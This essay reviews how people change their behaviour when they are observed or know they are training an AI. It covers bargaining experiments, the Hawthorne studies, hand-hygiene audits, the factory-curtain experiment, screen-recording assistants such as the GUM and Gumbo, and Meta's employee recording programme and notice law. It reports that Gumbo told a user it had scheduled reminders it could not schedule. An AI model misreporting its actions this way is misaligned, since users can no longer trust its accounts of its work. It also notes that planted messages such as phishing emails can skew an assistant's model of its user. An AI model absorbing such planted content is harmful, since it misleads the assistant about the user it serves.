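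*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) showed people examples of what a language model could infer from their phone data. Afterwards they felt less comfortable giving apps access to such data, especially if the inferences seemed accurate and made them uneasy. Of those who answered an optional question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. About a quarter of those who would not change said they were already careful.

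The study asked about intentions and did not check whether people later refused permissions. It was also about what an AI can infer from personal data, whether or not the data are used to train it. But it suggests that people may share less data after an AI makes an unsettlingly accurate guess about them.

### Is adapted behaviour an error or a message?

Treiman and colleagues mostly treat the changes they found as a problem for AI. Developers often assume that training data show how people normally behave, but these experiments show that people may behave differently because they know they are training an AI. On this view, the extra rejections distort the data.

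A player who rejects $2 to teach an AI to be fair is still expressing a preference. The choice in an ordinary game is between $2 and nothing, but in the training game the player may see it as a choice between $2 with an AI that makes low offers and nothing with an AI that makes fairer ones. The same person can therefore accept $2 in the ordinary game and reject it in the training game without being inconsistent, and it would be a mistake to interpret the rejection as if it had happened in the ordinary game.

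Which interpretation is more useful depends on what the AI is for. Suppose players normally accept $2 offers 75% of the time and $4 offers 95% of the time. An AI that proposes splits of $10 to maximise its own earnings would offer $2, because it would earn $8 × 0.75 = $6.00 on average, compared with $6 × 0.95 = $5.70 from offering $4. Suppose also that players who know they are training the AI accept $2 only 55% of the time, and $4 as often as before. The AI would then expect only $4.40 from offering $2, so it would learn to offer $4. By rejecting more of the low offers, the players would have got the fairer offers they wanted.

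An assistant trained on the same data to accept or reject offers on a player's behalf would reject $2 offers 45% of the time, while the player would normally reject them 25% of the time. The training data would be misleading unless the player wanted the assistant to be stricter than they are.

Lead researcher Lauren Treiman gives a similar example in the GovTech article, in which people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from careful driving could be more dangerous, because other drivers would not expect it to stop. But some people may want a car to drive more carefully than they do, while others may drive carefully only because they feel watched. Their driving would look the same in the data, so the developer would have to ask them or find other evidence to tell them apart.

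A message is also useful only if the machine interprets it as intended. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song would get the intended result if the service recommended more punk, but might hear the hated song again if it recommended songs that people had liked. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, and suggest that people might reject even more offers if they knew it was trying to maximise its own earnings.

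The idea of a message fits job applicants less well. An applicant who exaggerates their analytical skills is trying to get hired, and the employer has good reason to discount what they say. Some applicants may be acting more innocently, such as by choosing which of their real strengths to mention. The ranking task cannot distinguish these cases because it does not measure people's abilities.

A system may be wrong to follow even a sincere message. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users were showing Tay how they wanted it to behave, but they did not speak for everyone who would encounter it.

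Developers will often have data both from people who are trying to influence a system and from people who are not. Milli and Dragan's results favour treating behaviour as ordinary action when the developer cannot tell the two groups apart. But *Opting In?* suggests that developers could sometimes do better by recording what each user had read about the training. They could then compare readers with non-readers before combining their data, and ask some readers what they had been trying to achieve.

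## Field studies of people under observation

In the music and bargaining experiments, people believed for only a few minutes that a machine was learning from them. Field studies can test whether people also change their behaviour at home and at work, and for how long. But to measure reactivity, researchers need a baseline of what people do when nobody is watching, and they can't get one without some kind of observation. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study of malaria treatment in Tanzania, suggests that this difficulty is one reason rigorous evaluations of reactivity are rare.

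Detecting the effect of being studied can require data from outside the study, because the control group's behaviour may change too. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 trial of posters and pamphlets meant to encourage flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both the intervention and control groups, while public health data pointed to a decline. The researchers wondered whether the trial itself had changed behaviour in both groups.

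### The Hawthorne studies

In 1924, engineers began testing whether better lighting would raise output at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. They varied the light in three departments where women assembled relays and wound coils. In the famous textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. Further experiments, which lasted until 1932, varied conditions such as rest breaks and working hours. Many readers concluded that people work harder when they know researchers are studying them. According to *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, John French introduced the term "Hawthorne effect" in 1953.

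In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2011) report finding the plant's lighting data, which nobody had formally analysed and most experts thought had been destroyed. They call the usual descriptions of the results "entirely fictional".

In the 2009 working-paper version, Levitt and List explain how someone could have wrongly concluded that changing the lights raised output. The engineers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each change took effect on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because output was always very low on Saturdays.

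The longer trends are also ambiguous. In the second round of tests, the engineers varied the light in only one of the three rooms. Output there peaked about 20% above its starting level, but it also rose in the two rooms that were no longer part of the experiment. When the tests stopped for the summer, output fell in all three.

Levitt and List found that output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, after allowing for general trends and the amount of light. This difference disappeared when they added finer controls for room and month, so output did not jump when an experiment began or ended. They left open whether the experiments had a slower effect or something else was raising output in the first room.

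The later Hawthorne experiments also can't show whether people react to being studied, because managers changed several things at once. People may well react, but the evidence has to come from other studies.

### No single effect

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, collected 19 studies designed to measure the effect, nearly all of them in health research. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of it. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17, equivalent to the rate of a behaviour rising from 50% to about 54%. In the five randomised trials among them, it was 1.06, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 51.5%, and the confidence interval included no effect.

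The results behind these averages vary widely. Academic peer reviewers wrote reviews of about the same quality whether or not they knew they were in a study. Swedes interviewed before an election were slightly more likely to vote than those interviewed afterwards (95% against 93%). But ten paediatricians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 17% of viral cases when researchers taped their consultations and collected questionnaires, compared with 46% in other consultations.

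The antibiotic figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers measured prescribing differently in the two conditions. Even so, averaging these studies and applying the result to a new setting would make little sense. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that researchers know little about when such effects occur, how large they are or what causes them. In *Research participation effects*, also from 2014, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne propose the title phrase as a broader term for the ways in which taking part in a study can change people.

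### Telling some people and not others

Researchers can get a baseline by using a record that already exists and telling only some people that it is being studied. Schwartz, Fischhoff and colleagues (2013), in *The Hawthorne effect and energy awareness*, did this with household electricity use. They sent a random group of customers five weekly postcards saying that they were in a one-month study of electricity use. The cards offered no payment and no information about energy. The control group was sent nothing, and the researchers compared the two groups' monthly usage.

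A later conference summary, *Empirical Approaches to Examine the Study-Participation Effect in Consumer Energy Behavior* (2015), reports 6,350 participants. Households that received the cards used 2.2% to 2.9% less electricity during the study than the control group, and the difference vanished once the cards stopped. In a follow-up survey, people said the study had made them more aware of their electricity use.

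This is the cleanest design discussed here, because the cards were assigned at random and the control group did not know about the study. But the cards also reminded households about electricity, and five weekly reminders might have reduced their use even if nobody had claimed to be studying it. The experiment also measured an average, so a fall of 2.7% could mean that every household saved a little or that one in ten saved 27%. Someone using the records to learn about people's preferences would need to know which of these happened.

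Schwartz and colleagues also examined homes where smart meters, which track electricity use by the hour, had been installed but not yet activated. They found little evidence that installing a meter changed how much electricity people used. They treat this result with some caution because households were not randomly assigned to get meters.

### Sensors and visible auditors

Hospitals often send auditors to check whether staff clean their hands, and automatic sensors can record what happens when the auditors are elsewhere. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic location system to log each time staff cleaned their hands on two transplant wards over eight months.

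Staff cleaned their hands about three times as often in hallways where they could see an auditor as in hallways where no auditor was visible. The increase came after the auditor arrived, which suggests that it did not appear simply because auditors chose to visit at busy times.

Some later papers, including *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, describe this as a threefold rise in compliance, the share of required hand cleanings that staff actually do. But Srigley and colleagues counted hand cleanings, and compliance can't triple if it starts above a third. The hallway count might triple partly because staff clean their hands there, in front of the auditor, instead of inside a patient's room.

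*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that sensors in two rooms of a Brazilian intensive care unit recorded 70.6% compliance while human observers were also counting, and 40.3% when no observer was there. The same sensors measured both conditions, so the difference does not come from a change of instrument. But the sensors ran day and night, so the unobserved hours may have included different staff and different work.

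The Brazilian sensors may also have affected behaviour. If staff cleaned their hands more often because they knew about the sensors, the true unobserved rate would be below 40.3%. This kind of comparison estimates how much a human observer changes behaviour beyond any effect of the sensors, which may be less than the full effect of observation.

Sensors also miss context. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (2026) used Wi-Fi dispensers to count hand cleanings in intensive care and had to compare the count with the needs of a standard patient, although patients' needs varied widely. Ten observation periods over five weeks were still enough for a statistically significant result. A count can therefore reliably detect a change without showing how often staff should have cleaned their hands.

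### Covert observers

An observer who hides their purpose avoids this problem, because they can see whether a nurse is about to touch a patient. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* summarises earlier comparisons of open and secret observation. Compliance was 7 to 16 percentage points higher under open observation in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher in later ones, after a more detailed standard for hand hygiene came into use.

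Covert observation is hard to keep secret. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff describe nurses who noticed an auditor and went to warn colleagues in the next room. Some hospitals recruited students as observers, but staff worked out what the students were doing after about a month. Once staff know they are being watched, the covert baseline includes some of the effect of being watched, so the study underestimates that effect.

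*Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* describes a partial remedy for people changing their behaviour when watched. Observers had a cover story and watched for only 15 minutes at a time, because earlier work had found that hand cleaning tends to increase after about 15 minutes of observation. The resulting samples are short and mostly from weekday shifts. The method also requires deceiving staff, so a company that must tell its users about data collection could not use it.

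### Workers who hid their best methods

Observation made the hospital staff do more of what the rules required, but it made workers at a mobile phone factory in southern China less productive. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed three Chinese-born students on the factory's assembly lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

The other workers soon taught the students faster ways to do the job and told them to stop using them whenever a manager came near. For example, workers were officially supposed to fit each cover to a circuit board and then stick a barcode on it. Instead, they labelled whole trays of covers first, which one student estimated was at least four times as fast. The workers hid such methods because they could get into trouble for using them and because explaining them to managers took time. They earned a flat rate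 for each shift, so they had no piece rate to protect.

The workers also adjusted the official figures. One student noticed that the whiteboard at the end of the line always showed 240 units an hour, and that the worker who updated it never checked the computer. Managers who watched the line and read the board would have been misled about both the method and the pace of the work.

Bernstein returned to run an experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but a worker said that workers could be much more productive behind a curtain, so he tried that instead. He randomly chose two of about 16 lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, and had curtains put around them for five months.

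| | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216 units an hour | 240 units an hour |
| Other lines | 219 units an hour | 218 units an hour |

These figures count only units without defects and imply a gain of about 25 units an hour, or 11.5%. When Bernstein controlled for lasting differences between individual lines, the gain was roughly 15 to 17 units.

Workers gave about equal credit to three changes behind the curtain: they could fix problems as they arose, try out new methods, and avoid both interruptions and the effort of hiding what they were doing. Because the curtain did more than hide workers from managers, the gain can't all be attributed to their not being watched. Only two lines had curtains, so something peculiar to either line could also have affected the result.

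Being chosen for an experiment might have made the workers try harder. To rule this out, Bernstein points to the night shift, who believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. Their output also rose, from 212 to 247 units. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so the night workers would soon have worked days and could have noticed that nothing special happened then.

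The workers were trying to control what managers concluded about them. This is close to strategic adaptation, except that the observer was a manager rather than a learning system. A machine trained on what these workers did in front of managers would have learned the slow method, and its training data would have contained no sign that a better one existed.

### Before and after a disclosure

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Websites had already been counting visits, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the news. They did not have to recruit participants or place an observer in view.

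Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the calculation, after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and monthly views, which had been rising, began to decline. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

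News events could also explain the fall. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 probably sent many people to some of these articles, and their interest would have waned by the summer even without the leaks. Everybody heard about the leaks at about the same time, so there was no control group. Comparing the articles with less sensitive ones helps only if other events would have affected both sets equally.

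View counts also can't show what individual readers did. Some may have stopped reading about terrorism, while others may have read about it somewhere they considered more private. Both changes would lower the counts in the same way, although only the first group had given up the information.

Some people already suspected that governments monitored the internet and may have been avoiding these subjects before June 2013. Comparing the months before and after therefore measures only the additional effect of the news.

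### Does the change fade?

Researchers often hope that people will get used to observation, and one study in the review by McCambridge and colleagues supports this. When researchers sat in on consultations at outpatient clinics, the quality of care that patients reported rose by 13%, then returned to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. The researchers were still in the room, so the doctors seem to have got used to them.

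The electricity experiment is weaker evidence of habituation, because the effect ended when the postcards did. Hospital audits may be weaker evidence for the same reason. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) found that auditors' effect on hand cleaning appeared to last only a limited time, was weaker further from the auditor, and varied a good deal between audits. People who stop reacting after an observer leaves may react again at the next visit.

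At the phone factory, workers apparently never got used to being watched. The lines had always been open to view, yet workers were still hiding their methods, and the lines without curtains did not catch up with the curtained ones in five months. The doctors may have decided that the researchers posed no threat, but the factory workers could still get into trouble. If so, habituation depends on whether being watched still has consequences, though the two studies are too different to establish this.

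Many studies use the decline to estimate reactivity by discarding the first days of data and treating the later, steadier behaviour as normal. But behaviour can also change because people get tired or learn the task. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* reports that people who habitually slept too little improved between joining a sleep trial and starting treatment, and attributes this to a Hawthorne effect. Some improvement was likely anyway, because people who join a study during an unusually bad spell tend to get better without help.

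Behaviour can also level off under observation without returning to normal. Suppose hand cleaning starts at 60% under a new camera and levels off at 45%. The staff may have gone back to normal, or they may normally clean their hands 35% of the time and have kept part of the increase. No one can tell which from the camera data alone. The second possibility should be taken seriously because people in Treiman and colleagues' bargaining experiments kept rejecting low offers days after the training had ended.

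### Software that records continuously

None of these studies tested software that records someone's screen or conversations all day to train an AI system. The hospital hallway results probably depend most on a human observer, because staff respond when an auditor arrives, stands in view and leaves. Recording software provides no such cues unless it displays them, so sudden threefold changes seem unlikely. The Brazilian study also suggests that people react less to a device, since compliance was much lower with sensors alone than with a person present.

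Some evidence suggests that people change their behaviour when devices record them. The paediatricians changed their prescribing with a tape recorder running, although the questionnaires may have contributed. If Penney is right, learning who might see the records was enough to change what many Wikipedia users read, even with no observer in sight. The smart meters are only weak evidence that people ignore devices, because they were not yet active.

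The factory study suggests that it matters what a device records and who sees it. Computers there counted every unit, and managers and customers could follow the figures. The workers did not mind an accurate count, and those inside the curtain even asked for a large monitor to display it, but they hid how they did the work. Software that records only finished documents may therefore prompt less hiding than software that records each step, especially if a supervisor can replay the steps. Staff at Meta have objected to such recording, but people can object without changing their behaviour, or change it without objecting.

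The kind of behaviour probably also affects how much people change when observed. A 2024 expert review, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, says that the Hawthorne effect depends on how many opportunities there are to observe the behaviour, how rare the behaviour normally is, and how easy it is to comply. By this reasoning, an office worker would readily close a shopping site while the recorder is on, but would not become better at writing reports. A system that learned from the recordings might therefore be accurate about how the person edits text but not about how they spend a slow afternoon.

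A developer could measure some of this by copying the postcard experiment. Everyone would know about the recording, but only a random half would get weekly reminders of it. If the two halves behaved alike, reminders would not matter much. The comparison would not show how either half behaved before they knew about the recording, so the developer would also need records that people had left for other reasons before the announcement, such as the timestamps on saved files.

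## Case reports: recording people's computer use

Software that records people's screens all day is already in use. Researchers at Stanford University and their collaborators tested one such program on volunteers, and Meta installed another on the work computers of its US staff.

### How the General User Model works

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe the General User Model (GUM), a growing list of plain-English statements about one person, each with a confidence score. While the researchers were writing the paper, one author's list included the statement that they were struggling with the technical evaluation, with a confidence of 0.5. The GUM builds its list in five steps:

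1. **Observe.** A program takes a screenshot when the person types or uses the mouse. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, describes what was on the screen and what the person did.
2. **Audit.** A language model assesses what kind of information the description contains, whom it concerns and whether the person would want the GUM to have it. If it contains a banking password, for example, the GUM should discard it.
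3. **Propose.** The language model writes an explanation of what the description suggests about the person, then a statement, and then a confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date.
4. **Retrieve.** A search finds older statements that share words with the new one, favouring recent ones. The language model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated.
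5. **Revise.** The language model rewrites related statements in light of the new evidence and gives them new confidence scores.

In one example, someone switches between a draft and ice cream videos, and the GUM infers with a confidence of 6 that they periodically look at ice cream recipes while writing. Later the person sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and the GUM revises its inference to ice cream recipes regularly distracting them, with a confidence of 10. Both events are good evidence of an interest in ice cream, but weaker evidence of distraction, because the person might be organising dessert for an office party.

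The rule for ageing statements seems to contain a mistake. The GUM multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2αt), where t is its age in days and α is its decay score. Shaikh and colleagues give "is a PhD student" a score of 1.0 because it stays true for years, and "is debugging a memory leak" a score of 0.6 because it soon stops being true. But under this formula, a higher score makes relevance fall faster. After one day, the PhD statement would keep 14% of its relevance and the memory-leak statement 30%, so either the formula or the examples must be reversed.

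Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses the GUM to offer help nobody has asked for. After one author received a wedding invitation, Gumbo looked for places to rent a suit within the author's budget. For each possible suggestion, a language model estimates the probability P that the person would find it useful, the benefit B if they do, the cost C₁ of interrupting them with a useless suggestion, and the cost C₂ of withholding a useful one. Gumbo makes the suggestion if:

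P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

This is equivalent to P > C₁/(B + C₁ + C₂). If B is 6, C₁ is 3 and C₂ is 1, Gumbo will make any suggestion whose P is above 0.3. Too many suggestions still passed this test, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

### How accurate were the statements?

In the first evaluation, 18 people each fed 200 of their emails into a GUM. They then judged whether 30 statements were true, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. About 76% of the full system's statements were correct, compared with 73% and 74% for the simpler versions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants still preferred the full system's statements when they ranked the three versions.

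One of the correct statements, that the participant was aware of the risks of investing, reveals little because it would fit most adults. Some participants compared the GUM to an online personality quiz. Asking participants to judge a few statements written about somebody else would have shown how much of the accuracy came from descriptions that fit almost anyone.

Shaikh and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the confidence scores match the actual chance of being right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, while a version that could revise statements but not search for relevant older ones scored 0.36. Every statement with the maximum confidence was correct. But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would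 have scored about 0.18, only slightly worse than the full system.

The second evaluation tested Gumbo for five days on the computers of five people whom the researchers knew directly or through an acquaintance. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call this calibrated, although a system that always gave 50% confidence would have achieved a better score of 0.25. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements. This is probably safer than high confidence in false ones, but it means an application should not treat a confidence of 0.5 as even odds.

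Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent. Another 21% were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system after the study.

Some errors came from material that other people had put on the screen. A GUM treated a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, as evidence of the recipient's interests. An advertiser or attacker could exploit this by sending messages designed to change an assistant's model of its user.

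### Privacy and awareness of the recorder

The researchers used openly available models so that people could eventually run a GUM on their own computers. In the studies, the models ran on servers that only the research team could access. Gumbo's users could view, edit and delete the statements about them.

Participants in the email study flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements as violating their privacy. One participant was surprised to see friends' names. In the screen study, a participant had discussed sensitive topics with others. The GUM's audit counted this as permission, so the GUM stored inferences about those topics. People discuss private matters with those they trust, so such discussions are weak evidence that they would share the same matters with software.

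Participants also described how it felt to be recorded. One said they were careful at first but stopped worrying after about a day, while another said they remained aware of Gumbo throughout. These are recollections, and the researchers did not measure whether being recorded changed how anyone used their computer.

Gumbo's suggestions also changed the behaviour it recorded. One participant, prompted by Gumbo, listened to a podcast their adviser had recommended and then spent hours working on the ideas. Another watched video streamers that Gumbo had suggested. Gumbo collected data for 24 hours before making suggestions, but at least one participant was most self-conscious during that period. No part of that participant's record was therefore free of both reactivity and Gumbo's influence.

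### From describing people to predicting them

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongNAP, a system that predicts a person's next actions. It was trained on 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, recorded over four weeks in 2021. A vision-language model converted the screenshots into about 360,000 written actions. LongNAP reads 16 actions, searches its notes on the person's past behaviour and predicts the next eight. Another language model scores how closely the predictions match what the person did, and LongNAP receives this score as its reward.

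The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The average similarity score was 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.27 for the best competing method. About 17% of predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means the main actions were right even if some details or the order were wrong. This rose to 26% among the models' most confident predictions.

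One of the most predictable people used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. A model can predict the next survey without any information about whether the person enjoys surveys or needs the money. The researchers warn that a habitual procrastinator might not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate, but they also released a demo assistant that carries out predicted actions for the user.

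*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the reasons for behaviour. A language model looks for patterns and tensions across a person's activities, then repeats the process on its own conclusions. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the resulting statements an average of 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for the GUM's. The GUM's statements scored higher for accuracy, at 1.72 compared with 1.30. Explaining why someone acted requires more inference from the screenshots than describing what they did, so an explanation can be wrong in more ways.

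In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue that more data or better models are not always enough to identify a person's goals. Someone who looks up schools and budgets in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong. The researchers' system, Tempo, therefore supplements passive observation by asking people twelve questions before it starts recording and letting them correct its conclusions. In a week-long test, 14 participants rated 80% of the inferred life goals at least 1 for accuracy on the same kind of scale.

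Coco, a desktop assistant, learns when to offer help. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested it with ten people for a week. They counted a thumbs-up as a success, a thumbs-down or dismissal as an unwanted interruption, and a direct request for help while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. They combined these counts into an F1 score: 2 × successes / (2 × successes + interruptions + missed opportunities). The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week.

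Changes in the users could explain some of this rise. Suppose Coco has five successes, five unwanted interruptions and ten missed opportunities, for a score of 0.40. If the person gets tired of asking and makes only two requests, the missed opportunities fall to two and the score rises to 0.59, even though Coco is no better. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that people may want help without asking for it. The study also had no comparison group. It protected privacy better than the GUM studies did, because Coco processed the screen recordings on participants' own devices and the researchers collected only the three kinds of reaction.

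### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In the week of 20 April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing recording software on US employees' computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), based on internal memos, the software captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and takes occasional screenshots. Meta called it the Model Capability Initiative and said it would not use the data in performance reviews.

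Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, which draws on Reuters and Business Insider, adds that the software ran on a list of approved apps and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and a code editor, and that Meta did not record phones. A pop-up asked staff to enable the software. When an employee asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that this was not possible on a work laptop.

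By 3 June, Meta had made some concessions. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, relays a BBC report that staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. A staff petition had collected more than 1,500 signatures. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption.

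On 22 June, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Meta was pausing the programme after it had made sensitive data visible to the whole company. The next day, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) said that nobody knew how long the pause would last. On 15 September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described the programme as suspended after the protests and the leak. It is unclear whether Meta had resumed recording in the meantime or plans to do so.

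Meta said it wanted to teach AI agents how people use computers, including how they choose from dropdown menus and use keyboard shortcuts. It did not say it was trying to learn what its employees value. An agent could learn to use a menu from an employee who hated the task, so the programme is only indirect evidence about preference learning. Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings.

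News coverage of the programme describes what staff said about it but doesn't measure whether they worked differently. They had reasons to change how they worked. Geo News' *Meta deploys surveillance software to track employees' screen activity* reports that Bosworth wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them, and Reuters reports that Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce. An employee who feared training their own replacement might have kept their best methods out of the recordings, as the Chinese factory workers hid theirs from managers. The leak could also have made people more cautious, so recordings made after a restart might not be comparable with earlier ones.

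### Gaps left by pauses and exemptions

People who can pause a recorder will probably do so more often during some activities than others. Suppose staff improvise a task in 20 of 100 half-hour periods and follow the official procedure in the other 80. They pause the recorder during half of the improvised periods, because they worry about breaking rules, and during 5% of the official ones. The recordings will then contain 10 improvised periods and 76 official ones, so improvisation will appear to account for about 12% of the work instead of 20%.

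Like a log of copied answers, the recordings lack the information needed to correct this figure, but the company could calculate a range. If it knows that 14 of the 100 periods are missing, it can conclude that people used the improvised method in 10 to 24 of the 100. The range gets wider as people pause the recording more.

An exemption removes all of a person's recorded work. If lawyers and personnel staff are more likely to get exemptions because they handle confidential files, an agent will have few examples of their jobs to learn from. People who request an exemption because they value privacy may also have different preferences from colleagues who don't mind being recorded.

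These gaps matter less for Meta's stated aim, because a dropdown menu works the same way in a confidential document as in a public one. They would matter more if a company used the recordings to infer how staff like to work. Voluntary studies have similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues let participants pause the recording and delete images. Voluntary studies also have no recordings from people who refuse to take part, and one of Gumbo's five users said they would never have installed it if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

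### Notice and unaltered behaviour

Removing the pause button would close some of these gaps, and keeping the recorder secret would also prevent most reactivity. But people can't protect themselves from a recorder they don't know about. An employee couldn't keep a message from their doctor out of the recording, and neither could the doctor.

The law generally requires notice. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation collecting personal data from someone to tell them its purposes and legal basis at the time. It makes no exception for research that notice would spoil. Article 88 lets member states adopt more specific rules for employment, which must include safeguards for workers, particularly on transparency and workplace monitoring.

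An employer in the EU would struggle to rely on consent. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent should not be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent describe employees as unlikely to be able to refuse freely. The employer could instead claim a legitimate interest in the recordings. Staff could then object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their own situation, and the employer would normally have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds to continue. The recordings from a lawful programme could therefore have gaps that are not random.

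TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* says that US companies generally only have to inform employees about surveillance. Several state laws fit this description:

- **New York:** Section 52-c of the Civil Rights Law requires employers who monitor email or internet use to give written notice when they hire someone, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it.
- **Connecticut:** Section 31-48d of the General Statutes requires prior written notice of the types of electronic monitoring that may occur. It allows some monitoring without notice when an employer reasonably suspects certain kinds of misconduct, but curiosity about ordinary working habits would not qualify.
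- **Delaware:** Section 705 of Title 19 lets employers choose between an electronic notice on each day that an employee uses the company's email or internet access and a single notice that the employee acknowledges.

These three laws do not give staff a general right to refuse monitoring. In California, where Meta has its headquarters, section 1798.100 of the Civil Code requires covered businesses to disclose, at or before collection, what personal information they collect and why. The requirement has applied fully to employees' data since 2023.

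The form of notice could affect the data. Delaware law accepts either a daily notice or a single notice at hiring, but a daily notice reminds people of the monitoring, while a single notice is easy to forget. If staff respond to reminders as the households in the postcard experiment did, two companies with the same software but different notices could record different behaviour. An employer that chose the single notice to avoid reminding staff would be relying on them to forget something it was legally required to tell them.

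A company can sometimes avoid the conflict by telling people after they have acted but before it uses the record for a new purpose. According to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*, Meta's staff agree when they join that the company may monitor their work devices. A company that has lawfully kept security logs could tell staff before using the logs to study how they worked last year. The notice would come too late to change the recorded behaviour.

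Article 13 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, and Article 6 requires that purpose to be compatible with the original one unless the person consents or a law permits the use. Training an AI agent may be hard to justify as compatible with protecting a network. The old logs may also lack the detail a developer needs, and staff who knew about the security monitoring may have changed how they worked because of it.
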